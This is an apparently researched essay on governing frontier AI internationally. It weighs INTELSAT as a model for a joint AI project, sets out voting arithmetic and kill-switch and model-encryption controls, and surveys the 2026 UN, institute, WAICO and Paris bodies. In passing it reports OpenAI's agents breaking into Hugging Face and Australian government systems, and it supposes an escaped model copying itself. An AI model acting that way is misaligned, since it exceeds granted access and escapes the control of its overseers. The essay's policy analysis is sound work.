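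INTELSAT launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Other members had accepted American control partly because the treaty was temporary and promised a new negotiation. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It limited the United States to 40% of the votes, and management passed from COMSAT to INTELSAT itself by 1979. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows that each member's investment share now depended on its use of the satellites. The American share shrank as other countries' traffic grew. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Communist China had joined in 1977.

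Competition ended INTELSAT in this form. The private company PanAmSat began launching its own satellites in 1988, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes what followed. Private competitors objected to INTELSAT's immunity from lawsuits and its tax exemptions, while its decision-makers found that governments took too long to agree. INTELSAT announced in 1999 that it would privatise, and a US law of 2000 made its access to the American market depend on doing so. In July 2001 it transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda, and members received shares in proportion to their investment. A small treaty body remained to protect service to countries that might otherwise lose it.

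The United States kept a good deal of influence over INTELSAT after losing its majority, because INTELSAT still wanted American customers. Any member of a joint AI project would have similar influence if the project depended on its market, chips or electricity.

### When the largest member can be outvoted

Suppose members of a joint AI project have votes in proportion to their investment, and the largest member is called A. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, the other members can pass it without A only if they hold two-thirds between them. A can therefore block it alone with any share above one-third. With three possible shares for A, the results are:

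| A's share | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | A decides alone | A can block, but needs about 15 points from others to win |
| 40% | The others can outvote A if they stay together | A can block, but needs about 27 points from others to win |
| 30% | The others can outvote A even if a few of them side with it | The others can outvote A if nearly all of them agree |

INTELSAT's permanent rules gave small members another way to pass proposals. Under *Article IX*, as reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, a proposal could pass with two-thirds of the votes if at least four governors supported it, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, a United States with 40% of the votes could always block the first route by itself, because the other 19 governors held only 60%. But any 17 of those 19 could still pass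 the proposal by the second route, so the United States needed three allies to block it.

### An INTELSAT for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that INTELSAT shows states can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. They think it served the United States better than acting alone would have, because other countries would have resented a system imposed on them. They attribute its speed to the small number of negotiators and the decision to leave the hardest questions for later. They present INTELSAT as a useful model if states want a joint AI project, but don't claim that such a project is desirable.

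They point out several differences between satellites and AGI. AGI would matter much more to armed forces, which would make governments less willing to share it. INTELSAT's members could not use its satellites for specialised military services, and armed forces built their own. Governments also developed much of the early satellite technology, while companies develop AI. The United States depends more on its allies for AI, because it needs Taiwanese chips and Dutch chip-making machines. Those allies could hold out for better terms, whereas European governments in the 1960s considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology.

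INTELSAT's temporary treaty is the hardest part of its design to copy. Early control let the United States choose the type of satellite, but other countries could wait for their share of power to grow. A country with early control of AGI might keep its lead permanently, so a promise to renegotiate would be worth much less. MacAskill's plan could postpone the permanent agreement until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first, and the most important decisions might already have been made by then.

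In his proposal, the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

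The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of them. But MacAskill's draft treaty includes only the voting requirement. Without the consent requirement, the United States could make even major decisions alone if companies bought all of the 23% and nobody voted with those shares, because it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

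A government could also ignore a vote it had lost. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so MacAskill wants every founder's leaders to have a switch that can shut down any of the data centres. He would also, "if technically feasible", encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that six of them had to agree before a model could be used. Both ideas are sensible but hard to carry out. Soldiers inside a data centre might disable the switch. A model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, and the country that controls the building could then try to seize a working copy.

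### Would it slow the race?

The best reason for an exclusive project is that its members' companies would no longer race each other. In the earlier two-company game, A and B raced because each could take $6 billion in business from the other. If one project replaced both, it would earn the same $20 billion at either speed, so rushing would only add to the risk of an accident. MacAskill thinks a project that could stop work when it needed to, even for just a few months, would make the transition to superintelligence much safer.

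Countries outside the project could still race against it. MacAskill proposes that the project get so far ahead that it can stop without being overtaken, by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over its development. China might respond by racing harder or trying to sabotage the project. MacAskill would invite China to join, and would offer any country that gives up frontier training cheap access to the models and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. It is difficult to see why China would trust that promise when the United States would hold most of the votes. He acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible.

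Poorer countries would benefit, though perhaps less than one would expect from the percentages. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified and the project earned $1 trillion a year in profit, Kenya would receive about $600 million, or roughly $11 per person. That is more than Kenya receives from the AI companies now, but it would not give Kenyans much say in a project that might replace their jobs.

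### Who could abuse it?

MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main worries. At present, a president who wanted to use frontier AI against political opponents would have to win over or coerce several companies, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that some would resist. If there were only a single project, the president might need to give only one order.

He replies that a coalition is safer than one government because its members would demand checks out of fear of each other, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so several are less likely to choose tyranny than one. This is persuasive if the alternative is a project run only by the United States. It is much less persuasive if the alternative is several well-regulated companies, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan that gives one member 52% of the votes. The argument instead supports a limit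 like INTELSAT's 40%, which the United States accepted only after it had achieved its initial aims.

### One target for thieves

Supporters also expect one laboratory to be easier to protect than several. If four companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A joint project with a 15% risk would be an improvement, but it would also be a more attractive target because it would hold the best model in the world. Staff from nine countries would give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit, and MacAskill concedes that more participants could weaken security.

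Mistakes would also matter more, because if the project misunderstood how its model behaved, no competitor would have a different model that could reveal the error. The project could hire two teams to work separately and check each other, but that would cost more and give thieves a second target.

### Delays and reluctant companies

International laboratories are often slow. According to Chatham House, CERN's largest particle accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. The seven partners building ITER, a fusion reactor in France, agreed in 2006 to start it up within about ten years, but now expect its main research to begin in 2034. They make many of its parts in their own territories, which spreads the work among their industries but complicates the assembly.

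Chatham House replies that AI data centres can grow much faster than an accelerator, since operators can add chips in stages. A joint AI project could also limit political interference in purchasing as INTELSAT did, by requiring members to seek the best equipment at the best price and sharing out contracts by quota only among comparable bids. But INTELSAT took eight years from Kennedy's announcement to reach global coverage. An AI project that took as long would begin serious work after 2030, and by then companies might have built the AI it was meant to control.

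To save time, MacAskill would have the project hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The contractor would gain public money and larger training runs, and companies could buy equity in the project. A developer that lost the contract would have little reason to agree, because members would forbid it to train frontier models outside the project while it still owed money for computing power. Anthropic's obligations run to 2045. It could use some of that capacity to serve existing models, but it would surely demand compensation for the rest. The project could take over the contracts, which would also give it chips without years of construction, but its members would then owe the money.

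### Shares without a joint laboratory

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* offers a way to avoid these problems. Companies would continue to develop AI under rules set by governments, while people and institutions worldwide bought shares in them. Stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would make foreign investors' stakes safer. The paper argues that this would be more practical than a CERN or an INTELSAT for AI, especially if AGI is only a few years away. That is probably right, since stock exchanges already exist and no company would have to close.

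But most people in poor countries have no savings to invest, so a share offer would reach them only if somebody bought shares on their behalf. Owning shares may also bring very little control. Kenya's government could buy Anthropic's Class A shares and earn its portion of any dividends, but the trust and the founders would still choose the directors.

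## What have governments set up so far, and would one body do better?

No treaty yet obliges a state to let international inspectors into its AI companies or limits the computing power anyone may use for training. By December 2026, governments had created several bodies with milder powers, and the United States and China rarely support the same one:

| Body | What it may do | United States | China |
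|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence on AI every year | Voted against the list of members | Has two experts on it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring all countries together to talk | Resists a larger UN role | Favours a larger UN role |
| Network of safety institutes | Compare and improve tests of AI models | Member | Not a member |
| Council of Europe convention | Bind its parties to protect human rights | Signed in 2024 | Has not signed |
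| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation, with rules still taking shape | Not a member | Founder and host |
| US–Chinese incident channel | Let the two governments contact each other | Takes part | Takes part |

### The UN's panel and its yearly conference

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and report annually on what AI can do and what risks it carries, without prescribing policy. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the findings at the Dialogue, which cannot adopt binding rules. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) places the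 first Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker reported that it attracted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants.

The panel can work quickly. By late September it had published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But it has no right to see companies' records, so it can explain an incident only after someone else discloses it.

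Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the next scheduled chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. Any government may propose a new resolution before then. Oweke thought the hard part would be convincing the United States to give the UN a larger role.

### How the panel compares with the IPCC

The panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research for the IPCC. Its 195 member governments must agree on every line of each report's summary for policymakers. A full round of reports takes five to seven years.

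Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC slower but gives its findings political weight, because a government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later. Governments can also use the approval process to remove material they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts showing emissions by countries' income group from one summary, though the underlying report kept the data.

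The AI panel's members write their reports without line-by-line approval from governments. This suits a technology that changes within months, and it means no government can strike out a sentence about its own companies. But a government can more easily ignore a text it never approved. Line-by-line approval offers limited protection against this. The IPCC uses it, and the Trump administration still announced in January 2026 that it would leave.

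The dispute over the AI panel's independence is mostly about who sits on it. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the 40 members, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Particle News reported that the United States considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Lederer reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* that Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, the AI regulation expert Andrei Neznamov. After the panel presented its preliminary report in July, a critique in Tech Policy Press argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

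The selection process partly addresses this criticism. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and members serve as individuals rather than as delegates. A member who works for a state institution may still hesitate to embarrass it, but the other 39 members can object. The panel's lack of access to companies seems a greater threat to its usefulness than any one member's employer, because even independent experts cannot assess evidence they don't have.

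### Testers, a convention and an organisation in Shanghai

National AI safety institutes employ the people best equipped to examine a model on a government's behalf. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, and a year later ten members, including Australia, Kenya and the European Union, formed a network. Institutes in the network have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results differ. Belfield's five-phase plan for an inspecting agency would begin in roughly the same way.

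The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It cannot make a company hand over a model. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), points out that public agencies mostly depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which the paper estimates is less than a major AI company spends in a week.

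The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join. Parties must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's rules directly or choose other measures. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members.

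The convention would do little about frontier AI even if every signatory ratified it. It leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and covers research only where testing could interfere with people's rights. Its parties report to each other at a conference, which has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. It would not help a government trying to find out what OpenAI's agents had done, though it might help a patient whom a public hospital's AI had treated unfairly.

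China proposed its own organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and was still settling its leadership and governance.

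Many of WAICO's members are poorer countries that hope for technology and training, which the Western bodies have been slow to offer. Its two-thirds voting rule would in principle let members outvote China. But China is by far its leading AI power, and a member that relied on Chinese models would hesitate before voting to restrict them.

### What the leaders asked for in September

A more ambitious request came from Norway, Finland and others in the week of the UN's yearly summit. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

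1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a threshold of capability.

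The second request fits the Medicare breach better, because tests before deployment would not have covered the internal model behind it. If governments shared incident reports, an agency in one country could warn the others as soon as a company told it about a break-in.

The institution in the third request would be weaker than an agency that carries out inspections. Suppose states agreed that the threshold was an AI able to break into a hospital network without human help. When a developer's model passed that point, the institution would call governments to a meeting to decide what to do, presumably while the developer went on working. The leaders did not say who would set the thresholds or who would require companies to report crossing them. Without a reporting requirement, the institution might not know about the model until the news covered it.

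The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Germany's chancellor, the prime ministers of Australia and Canada, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Nearly all leading frontier developers are therefore based in countries that had not signed.

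The signatories have some influence over those developers. ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips, is based in the Netherlands, and AI companies want to sell in all these countries. But the leaders did not propose to withhold chips or market access from anyone who ignored them. They asked states only to "explore" an institution, which made the statement easy to sign and committed them to very little.

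### Paris and Bridgetown

France, which had not signed, announced its own initiative seven weeks later. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as having signed the Paris Call on 9 November. All but France had already signed the September statement.

The ten companies that joined matter more, because they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, though not Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. The companies, the governments and some research groups promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could help outsiders compare two models' safety results, which is hard when each company reports them differently.

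The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. That promise is only as strong as the national standards, and the US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the accord it signed with the American companies in September. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

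On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are.

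Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. A secretary-general can propose a framework and bring governments together, but only governments can adopt it.

### Washington, Beijing and a vote in New York

The US government had opposed global governance of AI before Guterres set his goal. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. Under President Joe Biden, however, the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

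China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot currently accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training. If they are right, both governments might refuse verification, even though they disagree about the UN's role.

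Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on something narrower after a three-day summit in Washington in September. They announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits for November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not include third countries, so Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

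Days after Guterres's appeal, a vote in a General Assembly committee showed how hard agreement at the UN will be. A Russian draft resolution affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and supported the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

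The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Norway, whose prime minister is the first signatory of the September call, also voted against the text. These governments had asked UN members to explore a new institution only two months earlier. They may have had good reasons to reject this draft, but a country's support for global rules evidently depends a good deal on who writes them.

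### One body or several?

A single body could replace this patchwork. In *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to compare a central AI institution with many separate ones. They argued that a central body would have more political power and cost its members less, because each member could send one team of experts to one place.

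The cost of taking part is already a problem. Zambia abstained in the November vote because developing countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. A government with three AI specialists cannot also follow a technical network, a human rights treaty and an organisation in Shanghai. Rich countries and large companies can attend everything, so having many bodies tends to favour them.

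Several bodies also make forum shopping possible, which means choosing whichever venue offers the most convenient rules. Suppose a developer needs one certificate to sell a model, and three organisations can issue it. As in the earlier example, three months' delay costs the developer $2 billion:

| | Length of test | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 6 months | $4 billion |
| Organisation B | 3 months | $2 billion |
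| Organisation C | 2 weeks | About $0.3 billion |

If every country accepts all three certificates, the developer goes to C, and so do its competitors. A and B must then shorten their tests or have no developers to test. Importing countries can prevent this by accepting only certificates that meet a common minimum, but they first have to agree on that minimum, which is most of the work of creating a single body.

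Forum shopping has also helped governments get past a deadlock. In the 1990s, talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention stalled because they required consensus. Canada and other governments negotiated a ban separately and completed it in 1997. More than 160 countries have joined it, although the United States, China and Russia have not. An AI agreement made the same way might bind most countries but leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

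The main arguments against a central body are that it would be slow and hard to fix. Cihon and his colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, whereas 125 countries needed 91 months in the trade round that began in 1986. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few states will accept and weak rules that suit everyone. The researchers concluded that a well-designed central institution for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a badly designed one that nobody could change might be worse than fragmentation.

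*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that several bodies will exist whatever anyone designs. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest, like those that deal with climate change. The paper argues that this suits AI because different problems need different members. A study of AI's effects can include everybody, while an urgent security agreement may need only a few countries. The paper also acknowledges that rivals such as the United States and China could set up competing bodies that undermine each other, and WAICO may be an example.

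Several bodies should also be more resilient than one, since one can continue when another is deadlocked. If each of three bodies had a 50% chance of deadlock in a given year, and the chances were independent, all three would be deadlocked only one year in eight. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the United States and China could each block progress on AI in all three. If the same government caused every deadlock, the chance of all three being deadlocked would still be 50%.

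The practical case for a single body is weak for now. A merger under the UN would need American support, which does not exist, and a merger outside it would probably lose either China or the United States. A central body without one of them would be coherent but would have little authority over AI development in the missing country.

The existing bodies could still remove some of the confusion by agreeing on shared definitions, without creating a new body. If they all used the same threshold for a serious incident and the same reporting form, a company could report a break-in once and every affected government would receive the report. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting and reporting incidents. Carnegie's paper similarly urges countries to negotiate common principles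 from the start, which would not require a new body either.

### Does it take a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better design will help much. They argue that binding coordination is close to impossible while the United States and China put national advantage first and companies know far more than regulators. Rapid progress may come only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They want governments to prepare for one by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are intolerable and giving safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

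Their argument fits the Chernobyl disaster quite well. When the Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the government in Moscow said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, members of the IAEA adopted conventions on early notification of accidents and on emergency assistance, and both the Soviet Union and the United States signed them. Negotiators finished the drafts in about four weeks, partly because IAEA experts had already written voluntary guidelines on the same subjects after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This supports the advice to prepare the texts early.

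After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents, which required little of them, but they did not agree to let outsiders check their reactors. They did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it has no compulsory inspections. Members instead report on their own plants and question each other at regular meetings. The notification convention also does not oblige a state to report an accident with a nuclear weapon.

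Chernobyl also cannot show that governments need a crisis to reach agreement. The Chatham House paper's three detailed cases are all crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. Comparing only crises cannot show how often governments reach agreement without one. Three Mile Island was also a crisis, but it led to guidelines rather than a treaty.

The events of 2026 follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and into Australian government systems, and by the end of November governments had produced the September call, the US–Chinese channel and the Paris Call. All three deal at least partly with incidents, but none makes inspection compulsory. The damage may have been too small to prompt more. Wilkinson and colleagues say that whether an event leads to reform depends partly on how leaders describe it, and Prime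 Minister Albanese said the direct implications of the Medicare breach were minor.

Waiting for a larger shock would be riskier with AI than with nuclear power. The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl thinned as it spread, but a capable AI model that escaped or was stolen could keep copying itself while diplomats negotiated. Governments needed five months in 1986, which was fast for a treaty, but that could be too long if swarms of AI agents improve as quickly as Amodei fears.
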